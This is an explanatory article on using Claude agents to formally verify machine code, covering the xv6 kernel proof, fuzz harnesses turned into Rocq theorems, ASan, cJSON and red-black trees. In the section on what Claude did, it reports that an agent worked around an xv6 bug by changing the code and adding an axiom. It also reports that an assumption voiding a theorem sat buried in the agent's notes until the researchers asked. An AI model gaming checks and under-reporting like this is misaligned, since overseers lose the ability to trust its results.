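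MachCSL handles locks with concurrent separation logic, in which a proof about some code may use a memory location only if the code "owns" that location. While the lock is free, the lock owns the counter. Code that acquires the lock takes ownership of the counter and must give it back when releasing the lock. The proof about the three instructions can therefore ignore the other processors. A general theorem guarantees that if the proofs of all the parts follow these rules, their results hold for every ordering. The ownership rules also exposed a bug in xv6. One function changed a process's record of its parent while holding the wrong lock, and the proof could not be completed because the function did not own that record.

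A second difficulty is that a processor keeps fetching instructions until the power fails, so a specification cannot describe the state at the end. Instead, each specification states that the machine can keep running safely from the start of a function if it can keep running safely from the point where the function returns. For example, the function that acquires a lock begins by putting 1 in register `a4`. The rule for that instruction reduces "safe from address `i`" to "safe from address `i + 2`, with `a4` equal to 1". The proof continues this way until the return instruction, and the caller's proof covers the code that follows.

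### What the proof and the tests found

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in its `grep` program. In one case, the kernel did not tell the processor to discard old instructions from its cache after loading a new program into memory, so the processor could run instructions from an earlier program. Finding this bug by proof requires a model of the hardware, because the rules of C do not include an instruction cache. xv6's developers had not found it in testing because they had tested only on the emulator QEMU, which did not show the problem.

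The proof also exposed an error in the official Sail model. When a processor marked an entry in the address lookup table as used, the model wrote the entry back without checking whether another processor had just deleted it. This could restore access to memory that the kernel had freed. Sail's developers agreed that it was a mistake.

To check the parts they had to trust, the researchers ran 77 small tests on their model and on an emulator, a RISC-V board and a simulated chip. They found 35 differences. Most were harmless, but their disk model always carried out requests in order, while the emulated disk could reorder them. They corrected the model and revised the affected proofs.

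### What Claude did, and what it could not do

The development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated some 330,000 of them, and AI agents wrote the rest. The effort took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus computer rental. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. In many of them, they just told an agent to finish the proof of a named function.

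In some prompts, the researchers supplied much more of the thinking. The agents were good at proving a function correct once its specification was clear, but bad at choosing the concepts for that specification. For the file system, the agents wrote specifications in terms of individual disk blocks, which soon became unmanageable. The researchers made them introduce files and directories as separate concepts, and the agents could then finish. The division of labour was much like that in Galois's experiment, but on a far larger scale and with two experts in charge.

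Agents also made mistakes that a proof kernel cannot catch. One failed to notice a bug in xv6 and worked around it by changing xv6's code and adding an axiom. The theorem about power failures assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, which made the theorem worthless. An agent had recorded this in its long project notes, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was complete.

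The main protection is that errors in the intermediate specifications don't matter if the final theorem is right and depends only on acceptable axioms. Apart from the Sail model, 4,627 lines of definitions determine the meaning of the theorem about what the user sees. That is a lot to read carefully, but it is about 0.3% of the whole.

The agents also made it practical to keep proofs up to date as the binary changed. Each change to xv6 moved addresses throughout the compiled kernel and broke proofs. The researchers updated the proofs for new versions 26 times, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time.

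MachCSL and the library project are closely connected, so their successes are not independent evidence. Zeldovich is also an author of Anthropic's October announcement, and the MachCSL paper thanks Theorem's Jason Gross for inspiring its authors to work on verification with agents. The tasks differed, however, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich could spend months finding the right concepts for one kernel, which would have been impractical for each of 123 libraries.

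## The theorem proved for each library

A fuzz harness becomes a theorem when a variable that stands for any input replaces the particular input that a fuzzer supplies. The theorem states that the harness will finish normally whatever the input. Anthropic calls this step "turning tests into proofs".

The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a similar step. Contributors had been writing conditions for the library's functions by hand, but progress levelled off around October 2025 with only a small fraction covered. A team at Amazon Web Services then built Autoharness, which finds every eligible function and calls it with symbolic inputs, which stand for all values of the right type. The verification tool Kani then tries to prove that the call cannot fail.

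That suits Rust, where a reference to an array usually carries the array's length. C functions often take a pointer and a length as separate arguments, and the language doesn't enforce that they match. For `copy_name(input, n)`, a tool that chose the two arguments independently would report a failure even with the check on `n`, because it would try lengths greater than the number of bytes in `input`. A maintainer's harness passes a pointer with the true length, which rules out those cases.

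### The statement in words and symbols

According to EconoTimes, the theorem is that, within a model of the machine, the compiled program exits normally for any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false.

Writing this in symbols takes a little notation. Let `B` be the binary, `d` the input, `|d|` its length in bytes and `N` the length limit. A state is a complete snapshot of the modelled machine, and `start(B, d)` is the state just after the system has loaded `B` with `d` waiting to be read. The arrow `s → t` means that the machine can go from state `s` to state `t` in one step, and `s →* t` means that it can get there in any number of steps. The simplest version of the theorem is then:

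```text
∀ d, s.   |d| < N  and  start(B, d) →* s   ⟹   s is not a failure
```

A program that loops forever satisfies this, because it never reaches a failure. To rule out endless loops as well, define a set of states called `Good` as the smallest set that obeys two rules:

1. If the process has exited normally in state `s`, then `s` is in `Good`.
2. If the machine can take at least one step from `s`, and every possible step leads to a state in `Good`, then `s` is in `Good`.

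The stronger theorem is:

```text
∀ d.   |d| < N   ⟹   start(B, d) ∈ Good
```

The word "smallest" excludes endless loops. If the only step from `s` leads back to `s`, Rule 2 puts `s` in `Good` only if `s` is already there, and nothing else puts it there. Failures are also outside `Good`, because a crashed process takes no further steps and has not exited normally. The stronger theorem therefore implies the simpler one.

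The published accounts do not make clear whether the theorem Claude proved includes termination. Taken literally, EconoTimes' phrase "exit normally" does. OpenNET reports only that no failures occur, which would be true of an endless loop. Including termination would match how fuzzers treat hangs, since OSS-Fuzz reports them as bugs. However, the theorems about xv6, which came from a closely connected effort, would hold for a kernel that froze. Termination is probably part of the result, but confirming this requires checking the formal statement. Even a theorem that includes termination sets no time limit, so a program could take years to decode one image and still satisfy it.

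### The limit on input length

EconoTimes gives the limit as "under 64 MB" and OpenNET as up to 64 MB. Strictly, 64 MB is 64,000,000 bytes, but programmers often write MB when they mean MiB (2²⁰ bytes), which would make the limit 2²⁶, or 67,108,864 bytes. A power of two would be a natural choice in a proof about machine code, but the accounts don't confirm it, and the difference is only about 5%. Both figures are far above the input sizes fuzzers usually try. AFL++, a popular fuzzer, generates inputs of at most 1 MB by default.

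The limit excludes some real bugs. JSON, a common text format for structured data, represents certain control characters with six characters each, such as `\u0001`. A string of such characters becomes six times as long when a program prints it as JSON. Suppose a library keeps the new length in a C `int`, which can hold numbers up to 2,147,483,647. The length is at most about 400 million for inputs under the limit, but it can reach 2.4 billion for a 400 MB input and overflow the `int`. The program may then allocate far too little memory. The theorem does not cover an application that could receive inputs this large unless the application enforces its own limit.

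### What one instruction does in the model

A theorem about "every run" needs an exact definition of a run. The state of a 64-bit RISC-V processor includes 32 general registers of 64 bits each, one of which always holds zero. It also includes the floating-point registers, the program counter (the address of the next instruction) and the contents of memory. The model also has to record which addresses the program may read, write or execute.

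Each step starts by reading the instruction at the program counter. Suppose this is `sb a4, 0(a5)`, which stores the lowest byte of register `a4` at the address in `a5`. A compiler could use it for the line `name[i] = input[i]` in `copy_name`. If `name` occupies addresses 1,000 to 1,007 and `i` has reached 8, the step looks like this (real addresses would be much larger):

| Part of the state | Before | After |
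|---|---|---|
| Program counter | 65,600 | 65,604 |
| Register `a4` | 65 | 65 |
| Register `a5` | 1,008 | 1,008 |
| Byte at address 1,008 | 0 | 65 |

In symbols, if `R` gives the registers' values, `M` the memory and `pc` the program counter, the new memory is `M` with the byte at address `R(a5)` changed to `R(a4) mod 256`, and the new program counter is `pc + 4`. Everything else stays the same.

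The store is a buffer overflow, but the processor performs it without a fault because the stack around `name` is ordinary writable memory. If `a5` held 0, the processor would signal a fault and Linux would kill the process, because Linux normally leaves the lowest addresses unusable. In the model, such a step leads to a failure. A proof about an ordinary binary therefore automatically excludes accesses to memory the program may not use, but it does not exclude overflows that land in memory the program may use.

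### How a run begins and talks to Linux

The binary file contains blocks of bytes, each with an address and a set of permissions. To build the starting state, the model copies each block to its address, reserves a stack, puts the program's arguments on it and sets the program counter to the entry point in the file. Execution begins in the C library's startup code, which runs before the harness. Leip's x86 theorem also covers a Linux process from start to finish, for an instruction set that is harder to model.

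A program has to make a system call to read a file or get more memory. On RISC-V, it puts the call's number in register `a7` and the arguments in other registers, then executes the instruction `ecall`. Linux runs thousands of its own instructions to handle the call, but a model of a single process can leave these out and treat the call as one step with a stated effect.

EconoTimes mentions only that the model includes Linux behaviour, without listing the calls. A small program that takes one input and exits doesn't need many. The main ones are:

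| System call | Use in a small harness | What a model must define |
|---|---|---|
| `read` | Get the input | How many bytes arrive, and where |
| `brk`, `mmap` | Get more memory | Which addresses become usable, and when Linux refuses |
| `munmap` | Return memory | Which addresses stop being usable |
| `write` | Print a message | The result that the program receives |
| `exit_group` | End the process | Whether the exit counts as normal |

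The theorem has to cover every run, not just one run for each input, because `read` can return different numbers of bytes on the same input. If a program asks for 4,096 bytes, Linux may return fewer, and the program has to ask again for the rest. A cautious model allows any number from 1 up to the amount requested, as long as that many bytes remain. Assuming that `read` always returns as much as possible would make the proof easier, but the theorem would no longer cover runs in which it returns less.

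### One thread and a fixed amount of memory

The model covers one thread in a statically linked program, with musl as the C library and a fixed memory budget. With a single thread, nothing else changes the program's memory between two of its instructions, so the proofs avoid the interleavings that made the eight-processor xv6 proof difficult. Static linking fixes all the code in advance. A program that loads its libraries at startup can behave differently after someone updates one of them.

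The memory budget matters because parsing an input can take much more memory than the input itself. cJSON, a small C library for reading and writing JSON, uses 64 bytes on a 64-bit machine to record each value it reads. Each value in the input `[0,0,0,…]` takes only two bytes, so a 64 MB input of this kind contains 32 million values, and their records take about 2 GB.

When the budget runs out, `malloc`, the function that allocates memory, returns a null pointer. cJSON then frees what it has built so far and returns a null pointer itself, and the run still ends normally if the harness checks for that result. If another library used the null pointer from `malloc` without checking it, the program would crash, and the theorem would be false unless the budget was large enough to prevent this. Real systems are less predictable than a fixed budget, because Linux may kill a process when memory is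 short, whatever the process's code does.

The stack is also limited. cJSON reads nested lists with recursive functions, and each call takes stack space. An input of 60 million opening brackets would exhaust the stack if cJSON followed them all, but by default it stops after 1,000 levels. A proof has to show that 1,000 levels fit in the modelled stack, along with everything else the program stores there.

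### Turning memory errors into visible failures

The overflow in `copy_name` was an ordinary step in the machine model, but AddressSanitizer (ASan) can turn it into a failure. ASan divides memory into groups of eight bytes and keeps one extra byte, called a shadow byte, for each group. A shadow byte of 0 means the program may use all eight bytes. A value from 1 to 7 means it may use only that many, counting from the start. A negative value means it may use none.

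Before the program stores one byte at address `a`, the inserted code does the following:

```text
v = shadow[a / 8]                  (rounding down)
if v ≠ 0 and a mod 8 ≥ v:  report an error and stop
store the byte at a
```

The array `name` fills addresses 1,000 to 1,007, which is group 125, so that group's shadow byte is 0. The overflow at 1,008 falls in group 126, part of the forbidden zone after the array. Group 126's shadow byte is negative, so the program stops with an error. If the array had 13 places instead, the shadow byte for group 126 would be 5. Address 1,012 would pass because 1,012 mod 8 is 4, which is less than 5, and address 1,013 would fail.

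With these checks in the binary, the specification doesn't need a definition of memory safety. An ASan error ends the process abnormally, so a theorem that every run exits normally implies that no run reaches the error branch. Claude would still have to prove that, before every checked store, `v` is 0 or `a mod 8` is less than `v`. That requires an invariant that connects the shadow bytes to the buffers in use and that the program preserves each time it allocates or releases memory.

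### Errors that ASan does not catch

A theorem that relies on ASan to define a memory error also inherits ASan's gaps. *Tips for more effective fuzz testing with AFL++* (2025), whose author has fuzzed about 1,000 projects, describes several. One involves memory that a program has allocated but not yet filled. By default, ASan writes a pattern into only the first 4 KiB of each new allocation. If a program allocates a larger block and immediately calls `strlen`, which counts characters until it finds a zero byte, `strlen` will almost certainly find one after the pattern, and ASan will report nothing. The author missed a number of bugs this way before noticing the limit.

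Containers in C++ cause a similar problem. A list might have room for 16 elements but hold only 10. Reading the twelfth is a mistake, but ASan doesn't report it because the address is inside the list's allocation. The author recommends turning on extra assertions in the C++ library to catch such reads, and changing an ASan setting to detect when code uses a local variable after its function has returned. ASan also normally misses an overflow from one field of a C structure into the next.

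A proof about machine code handles these missed errors better than a fuzzer does. If a write skips the forbidden zone and lands in another live buffer, the model changes that buffer, and the proof must show that the program still exits normally. Such an error can remain only if it never leads to a crash, an ASan report or a failed assertion in that binary, though it might still corrupt the program's output or copy private data into it.

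### The proved binary and the one people use

Neither EconoTimes nor OpenNET says whether the binaries include ASan's checks. EconoTimes lists memory-safety errors separately from crashes, which suggests that the checks are included, since an ordinary binary cannot detect an overflow into usable memory. OSS-Fuzz also normally builds harnesses with ASan. However, the version of ASan in Clang, the compiler that OSS-Fuzz uses, does not support static linking, so the project would have needed a replacement for ASan's supporting code.

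If the binaries do include ASan's checks, the theorems are not about the builds that people use. ASan typically makes a program about half as fast, so developers leave it out of released software. The theorems would still be strong evidence about the source code, because they would rule out any overflow that ASan can detect, for every input the harness can pass on. But applying them to a build without ASan means trusting the compiler again. The compiler might remove a check such as `buf+len < buf` from one build and not the other. Buffers that ASan separates with a forbidden zone may also be side by side in a build without it, so an overflow that ASan missed may be harmless in the first build and harmful in the second.

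If the binaries do not include the checks, they are closer to what people run, but the theorems need another definition of a memory-safety error. Without one, the theorems would exclude only errors that eventually make the program fail, so they would allow an overflow into unused padding.

Some theorems probably also concern modified source code. According to EconoTimes, Claude patched bugs that it found, and Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, which implies that other targets did need changes before they could be proved. Anyone using an older release of one of those libraries may still have the bug. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, so Claude attempted more than the 239 harnesses.

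### cJSON's harness

The harness in cJSON's own repository is short enough to follow in full. This version replaces some repetitive code with comments:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size <= 4) return 0;
    if (data[size-1] != '\0') return 0;
    /* return 0 unless data[0] to data[3] are each '0' or '1' */

    cJSON *json = cJSON_ParseWithOpts((const char *)data + 4,
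                                      NULL, data[1] == '1');
    if (json == NULL) return 0;

    /* print json in the style that data[2] and data[3] select,
       then free the printed text */

    /* if data[0] is '1', copy the input and run
       cJSON_Minify on the copy, then free it */

    cJSON_Delete(json);
    return 0;
}
```

In the example input `0110{"a":[1,2]}` followed by a zero byte, the first four characters are settings and the rest is JSON. The harness parses the JSON into a tree of records, prints the tree as indented text, discards the text, deletes the tree and returns. If the first character were `1`, it would also call `cJSON_Minify`, which removes spaces and comments from JSON.

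Among inputs of any fixed length above four bytes, only one in 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, passes the checks at the top. Proving that the harness returns is easy for inputs that fail these checks. The hard part of the theorem is about the inputs that pass, which include every JSON text within the length limit, valid or malformed.

For those inputs, a theorem of this form covers the parser, three printing functions, the minifier and the code that deletes the tree. It also covers the parts of musl, the C library, that this code uses. cJSON relies on musl to allocate memory and to convert numbers between text and floating point, so a crash in musl's number conversion would make the theorem false even if cJSON's own code had no bug.

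### What the harness leaves out

The harness never calls `cJSON_GetObjectItem`, which applications use to look up a field by name, or cJSON's separate utilities for finding and changing parts of a JSON document. No theorem about this harness could therefore have revealed CVE-2025-57052, a bug reported in those utilities in 2025 that made the library accept letters as digits when reading a position in a list.

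For some code, the theorem covers only the arguments that the harness supplies. `cJSON_ParseWithOpts` looks for a zero byte to find the end of its input, and the harness rejects any input that does not end with one. An application that passes text from a network connection without adding the zero byte can make the function read past the end of the buffer. The theorem still holds, because the harness never makes such a call.

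The theorem also doesn't cover wrong output, such as the grey rectangle returned by the image decoder. cJSON's harness discards the printed text, so a parser that turned every `true` into `false` would still satisfy the theorem.

Because the model has only one thread, it also cannot represent errors that arise when threads share data. For example, cJSON stores the position of its latest parsing error in a variable that all threads share. If two threads parse different texts at once, one can overwrite the position that the other needs. cJSON's documentation warns users about this.

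The theorem doesn't cover how long a computation takes, either. This hardly matters for cJSON, but it can for a library that handles secrets. If a function compares a password with a guess one character at a time and stops at the first difference, an attacker may be able to work out the password from small differences in response time. The function is still safe in the theorem's sense because it always returns. OpenNET also lists abnormal hardware behaviour among the risks that the proofs leave out. An example is a fault that changes a bit in memory when no instruction has written to it.

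### Theorems about correct output

Some harnesses check for more than crashes. A harness for a compression library might compress its input, decompress the result and use an assertion to stop the program if the output differs from the original input. The theorem that no assertion fails then implies that compression loses no data for any input under the limit, which is close to the main theorem about lean-zip. How much correctness each of the 239 theorems covers therefore depends on the assertions in its harness and library.

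A few of the project's proofs went beyond fuzz harnesses. OpenNET reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's zlib implementation conforms to RFC 1950, the standard for the zlib format. The standard specifies a short header, the compressed data and a checksum for detecting errors. A decoder that always returned an empty result would not conform to it, though it could pass a harness with no assertions.

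Claude also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and used Verus, a verification tool for Rust programs, to prove that it matches the behaviour of CPython, the standard Python interpreter. CPython is a large C program with no official mathematical definition of its behaviour, so the proof depends on a description that could be wrong. To look for differences, the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs in both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs and differed for roughly 850, which OpenNET reports were known edge cases.

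## How Claude built the proofs

A harness's theorem covers inputs of up to 64 MB, and a loop that handles one byte at a time may run tens of millions of times on such an input. The number of passes also varies with the input, so a proof can't follow the instructions from start to finish. It needs an invariant, which is a statement that holds every time execution reaches a given point.

### A proof about eight instructions

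The function below is an invented example that copies bytes from one buffer to another. The caller puts the destination address in register `a0`, the source address in `a1` and the number of bytes in `a2`.

```text
L0:  beq  a2, zero, L7    if a2 is 0, jump to L7
L1:  lbu  a3, 0(a1)       load the byte at address a1 into a3
L2:  sb   a3, 0(a0)       store that byte at address a0
L3:  addi a0, a0, 1       add 1 to a0
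L4:  addi a1, a1, 1       add 1 to a1
L5:  addi a2, a2, -1      subtract 1 from a2
L6:  j    L0              go back to L0
L7:  ret                  return to the caller
```

Let the destination buffer start at address `D` and have room for `C` bytes. Let the source start at `S`, and let `n` be the number of bytes to copy. The function is safe only if the source has at least `n` readable bytes and `n ≤ C`. These two conditions are the function's precondition, and the caller must ensure they hold.

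The invariant is about the moment when execution reaches `L0`. It states that for some whole number `k` from 0 to `n`:

```text
a0 = D + k        a1 = S + k        a2 = n − k
```

It also states that memory outside the destination buffer is the same as when the function began. The number `k` counts the bytes copied so far. No register holds it, and the author of the proof has to think of it. The proof then has three parts:

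1. **The first arrival at `L0`.** The registers hold `D`, `S` and `n`, so the invariant is true with `k = 0`.
2. **One pass.** Suppose the invariant holds at `L0` and `a2` is not 0. Then `n − k` is not 0, so `k < n`. `L1` reads address `S + k`, which is one of the `n` readable bytes. `L2` writes to `D + k`, and because `k < n ≤ C`, that address is inside the buffer. `L3` to `L5` leave the registers at `D + (k + 1)`, `S + (k + 1)` and `n − (k + 1)`. When `L6` jumps back to `L0`, the invariant is true again with `k + 1` in place of `k`.
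3. **The exit.** If `a2` is 0, the function returns without touching memory again.

The invariant holds by induction every time execution reaches `L0`. The only store is at `L2`, and execution can get there only through `L0`, so no write falls outside the buffer. The function also finishes, because `a2` falls by 1 on each pass and the loop stops when `a2` reaches 0.

None of this shows that the function copies the right bytes. Proving that would require a clause in the invariant stating that the first `k` bytes of the destination match the first `k` bytes of the source, and a precondition that the buffers don't overlap. A proof that a harness never crashes can often omit these facts, but it needs them if later code relies on the copied data.

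A proof assistant requires much more detail. The binary encodes the instruction `sb a3, 0(a0)` at `L2` as the number `00D50023` (in base 16), and the proof has to show that the machine model decodes this number as that store. It also has to show that the store changes no register except the program counter, and that the additions do not wrap around at 2⁶⁴. OpenNET's figures imply about 33 lines of Rocq per instruction, so these eight instructions would take about 270 lines.

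### From one function to a whole program

Once a function has a proof, proofs about code that calls it can use the result without analyzing the function's body again. They must show that the function's precondition holds at the call, and can then assume whatever the function guarantees when it returns. The precondition and the guarantee together are sometimes called the function's contract.

Suppose `copy_name`, with its check `if (n > 8) return;`, called the function above. The proof of `copy_name` would have to show that `n` is at most 8, but the check doesn't guarantee this. In C, `n` is a signed number, so −1 passes the check. The copying function counts down to exactly 0, so it would treat −1 as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. This bug would prevent the proof from being completed.

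Contracts for machine code also include guarantees that a C programmer takes for granted. A function must return to the place that called it, restore the stack pointer and preserve the registers that callers rely on. This is easy to prove for the copying function because it never touches the registers involved. A larger function saves its return address on the stack while it calls others, so its proof must show that no write in between changes that address. That proof needs the clause about memory outside the buffer, because without it the proof could assume nothing about the caller's data after a call.

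Real library code needs other kinds of invariant. The musl version of `strcmp` has no count to limit its loop, which compares two strings one character at a time until it finds a difference or a zero byte. A suitable precondition is that both strings end in a zero byte. The invariant is that the first `k` characters are equal and none of them is zero, so the loop cannot have passed the end of either string.

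### From harness to checked proof

The project compiled each harness and automatically turned it into a theorem about the resulting binary. Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq, and the proof kernel checked it.

A theorem about 18,000 instructions is too large to prove in one attempt, so agents can divide the binary into its functions. An agent can write a contract for each function and prove the main theorem assuming that all the contracts hold. In Rocq, an agent can end an unfinished proof with the command `Admitted`, which lets other proofs use the statement before it is proved. Several agents can then work on different functions at once, and the proof is complete when no `Admitted` remains.

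Choosing a function's contract is difficult because both the function's own proof and its callers' proofs depend on it. If the contract guarantees too little, the callers' proofs fail, and if it guarantees too much or has too weak a precondition, the agent can't prove the function itself. Recursion makes this harder. In cJSON, the function that reads a value calls the one that reads a list, which calls the first one again for each item. Each proof relies on the other function's contract, so an agent has to prove them together, by induction on how deeply the lists are nested.

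Rocq's responses help an agent find a mistake. Suppose an agent working on the copying loop had left `a2 = n − k` out of the invariant. When its proof reached the store at `L2`, Rocq would show the facts available and, below a line, the statement still to prove:

```text
a0 = D + k
0 ≤ k ≤ n
n ≤ C
a2 ≠ 0
--------------------
k < C
```

The facts above the line allow `k`, `n` and `C` all to be 8, which would make `k < C` false. This can't happen in the program, because `a2` would be 0 by then and the loop would have ended, but nothing above the line connects `a2` with `k`. The agent can add a clause that does, show that each pass through the loop preserves it, and run Rocq again. With that clause, `a2 ≠ 0` gives `k < n`, and `k < C` follows.

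Rocq can only report that the proof is unfinished. The message would be similar if the program really could write past the buffer, so an agent has to work out whether to change the invariant or report a bug. The agent can use the library's source code as a guide without the proof depending on it.

### The agents and the people

EconoTimes and OpenNET do not give the version of Claude used or say how many agents worked at once. The number must have been large, because Claude wrote about a billion lines of Rocq in a few weeks. Over four weeks, that is about 400 lines every second.

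The volume of proof also limits how closely people could have supervised the work. For the xv6 kernel, Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed one prompt for every 264 lines of proof. At that rate, the library proofs would have needed about 680,000 prompts, or more than 1,500 a day for four weeks from each of the 15 authors Anthropic lists. People must have left most decisions about individual functions to the agents. Delegating these decisions was easier than for xv6 because the harness had already defined the final theorem.

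Large groups of agents do not automatically work well together. In Anthropic's project on Fermat's Last Theorem, agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The project succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics that Tianyi Peng designed with collaborators at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements, which the agents used to decide what to prove next.

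For Fermat's Last Theorem, someone has to decide which intermediate theorems to put in the graph, but a compiled program already contains most of a similar graph, because its instructions show which functions call which others. Calls through function pointers are an exception. The address of the next function depends on data, so the proof has to establish which addresses are possible. The graph doesn't include the contracts either, and the agents still had many to invent because there were thousands of loops and functions.

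### Programs that write proofs

According to press accounts of the project's technical report, Claude wrote its own tools, which produced more than half of the proof text. For xv6, they produced only about a fifth.

The copying loop suggests what such tools can do. The six instructions from `L1` to `L6` contain no decisions, so a program can work out their combined effect by carrying symbols instead of numbers through each instruction. This technique is called symbolic execution. Including the test at `L0`, the result for one pass is:

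```text
If a2 ≠ 0, the byte at a1 is readable and the byte at a0 is writable,
then the machine gets from L0 back to L0, and:
    a0 and a1 have each gone up by 1
    a2 has gone down by 1
    a3 and the byte at the old a0 hold the byte read from the old a1
    nothing else has changed, apart from the program counter
```

A tool can print this statement as a Rocq theorem, with a proof that goes through the instructions one at a time. The tool doesn't need any information about the loop's purpose. The agent still has to supply the invariant and the precondition, but it can check them against one summary instead of seven instructions. For a long function without loops, the tool may generate nearly all of the proof.

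Writing a tool makes sense when the same kind of step occurs thousands of times. A language model that writes each step from scratch is slower and may make a different mistake each time. A mistake in a tool usually breaks many proofs in the same way, so one correction fixes them all. Nobody has to trust the tool, because the proof kernel checks its output.

Generated text also helps explain why the proofs are so long. A person would usually try to write one general tactic that handled every ordinary instruction, then call it with a short command. A generator can instead print the details for each instruction separately. This makes the proof longer, but Rocq has less searching to do, and each piece is small enough to check and repair independently. A large part of the 180 million lines is therefore closer to compiler output than to original argument.

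The accounts credit the project to Anthropic and Theorem together and do not separate their contributions. The design is very similar to Theorem's lf-lean. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic is publishing some trusted components for the first time, which implies that others were already public. Judging from its earlier work, Theorem probably contributed the general method and some of the supporting software.

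### A billion lines written, 180 million kept

The billion lines Keles mentions are everything Claude wrote, and the 180 million are the finished proofs, so Claude discarded more than four lines for each one it kept.

Some of this waste comes from ordinary trial and error. An agent may write hundreds of lines before it finds that an invariant is too weak. Changing a contract can waste more work. Suppose the contract for `malloc` states that a successful call returns a block of the requested size, but omits that the block does not overlap any block already in use. Proofs about functions that allocate one block may succeed. But the proof for the first function that fills two blocks will fail, because it cannot rule out that writing to one block changes the other. Someone then has to strengthen the contract, prove `malloc` again and perhaps adjust every proof that used the old version.

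A patch to the program can have the same effect if it moves addresses, as the changes to xv6 did. Improving the tools also replaces working text with new text. A generator that runs ten times writes ten versions of its output, and the project keeps one.

The discarded lines may still have been useful, since a failed attempt can reveal which invariant is needed. In the Fermat project, the efforts that failed before the change of platform supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate. A group of agents can also start again the same day to get a slightly better contract, which a person who had spent a month on the proof would be reluctant to do.

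### cJSON: 391 lines of C and 630,000 lines of Rocq

The reported figures for cJSON, whose harness appears above, are 391 lines of C and about 630,000 lines of proof. cJSON's main source file has more than 3,000 lines, so the 391 are presumably only the lines that the harness can reach. Only about a tenth of the proof, or 63,000 lines, is about cJSON itself.

That is still about 160 lines of Rocq per line of C, compared with just over 20 lines of proof per line of C for seL4. At 33 lines of Rocq per instruction, the total corresponds to about 1,900 instructions, or five per line of C, which is plausible for compiled code.

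Some of the invariants for this part are like the one for the copying loop. The parser keeps its position in the text as an offset, and the proof must show that the parser never reads beyond the text's length. Other invariants describe the tree of records that the parser builds. Each record can point to the next item in its list and to the first item of a list inside it. `cJSON_Delete` follows these pointers and must reach every record exactly once. If two records pointed to the same inner list, the function would free that list twice, which is a memory-safety error. So the parser's contract must guarantee a proper tree, and the printing functions must leave it intact.

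The other roughly 570,000 lines concern the rest of the binary, including musl's startup code and its memory allocator. The parser calls `malloc` for every record, and the allocator tracks which memory is free. The allocator's contract depends on an invariant about all of this tracking data, which must hold after every allocation and release, in any order the input can cause.

Printing numbers in cJSON shows how a short line of C can require a long proof. To print a number that is not a small integer, cJSON calls `sprintf` with a precision of 15 significant digits. It then reads the text back, and if the result is not close enough to the original number, it calls `sprintf` again with 17. The text goes into a 26-byte buffer, but `sprintf` isn't given the buffer's size and writes as many characters as the number needs.

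The longest possible text, such as `-1.2345678901234567e+308`, has 24 characters: a minus sign, 17 digits, a decimal point and five characters of exponent. With the zero byte that marks the end, `sprintf` writes 25 bytes, one fewer than the buffer holds. A programmer can check this count in a minute, but the proof has to derive it from musl's instructions for every floating-point number that could reach them. musl does the conversion in a 128-bit number format that RISC-V processors normally don't support, so even an addition in that format is a call to another routine with its own loops and special cases.

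The ratio of 630,000 lines to 391 exaggerates the difficulty of verifying cJSON, because most of the proof is about code that many other C programs also contain. The ratio better reflects the work of starting from scratch.

### cpp-httplib: the height of a tree

cpp-httplib is a C++ library for writing web servers and clients. Its proof, like cJSON's, had to show that recursive calls cannot exhaust the stack. cJSON's parser has a fixed limit on nesting depth, but the relevant recursion in cpp-httplib is in the C++ standard library, which has no such limit. Claude had to derive a limit from the shape of the data.

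The data is in a red-black tree, which keeps entries in order so that a program can find any of them quickly. For example, cpp-httplib stores the parameters of a web request this way. Each entry is a node with up to two children, with smaller names to the left and larger ones to the right. The common C++ libraries delete a tree with a function that calls itself on a node's children, so the depth of the calls depends on the tree's height, the number of nodes on the longest path down from the top.

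In a simple ordered tree, an attacker could make this path very long by supplying names in alphabetical order. Each new node would go to the right of the last one, and the tree would become a single chain. If each call uses 48 bytes of stack, deleting a chain of a million nodes could take 48 MB. Linux usually allows 8 MB, so the program would crash.

A red-black tree prevents such chains by giving each node a colour and following these rules:

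- The top node is black.
- A red node has no red child.
- Every path from the top to a missing child contains the same number of black nodes, `b`.

Let `h` be the height and `n` the number of nodes. No path can end before it has passed `b` black nodes, so the first `b` levels must be full. Full levels contain 1, 2, 4 and so on, which add up to 2ᵇ − 1, so `n ≥ 2ᵇ − 1`. On the longest path, the first node is black and no two red nodes are adjacent, so at least half the nodes are black and `h ≤ 2b`. Putting these together gives:

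```text
h ≤ 2 log₂(n + 1)
```

For a million nodes, the height is at most 39. The proof doesn't need a careful estimate of how many nodes an input can create. If each node takes at least 64 bytes, a tree that filled the 64-bit address space would have at most 2⁵⁸ nodes and a height of at most 116. At 48 bytes per call, that is less than 6 KB of stack.

This argument is standard. Rocq textbooks contain proofs about red-black trees, but in those books a tree is a mathematical object that obeys the rules by definition or after a short program has rebuilt it. In the binary, a tree is a set of memory blocks connected by addresses, and each block stores its colour. Before using the formula, a proof has to show that the compiled code for adding an entry preserves the rules.

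The code first adds the new node as red, which leaves the number of black nodes on every path unchanged. If the parent is also red, two red nodes are now adjacent. If the parent's sibling is red too, the code paints the parent and sibling black and the grandparent red, unless the grandparent is the top node, which stays black. This can move the conflict two levels higher, so the code repeats the check there. If the sibling isn't red, the code rearranges a few nodes, repaints them and stops. The invariant for this loop is that all the rules hold except that one red node may have a red parent.

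The rearrangement is the most delicate step because it changes several pointers one after another, and partway through, the blocks in memory do not form a proper tree. The proof has to follow each store and show that by the end every node is again reachable by exactly one path. If a pointer led back to an earlier node, the deletion function could call itself until the stack ran out, regardless of the nodes' colours.

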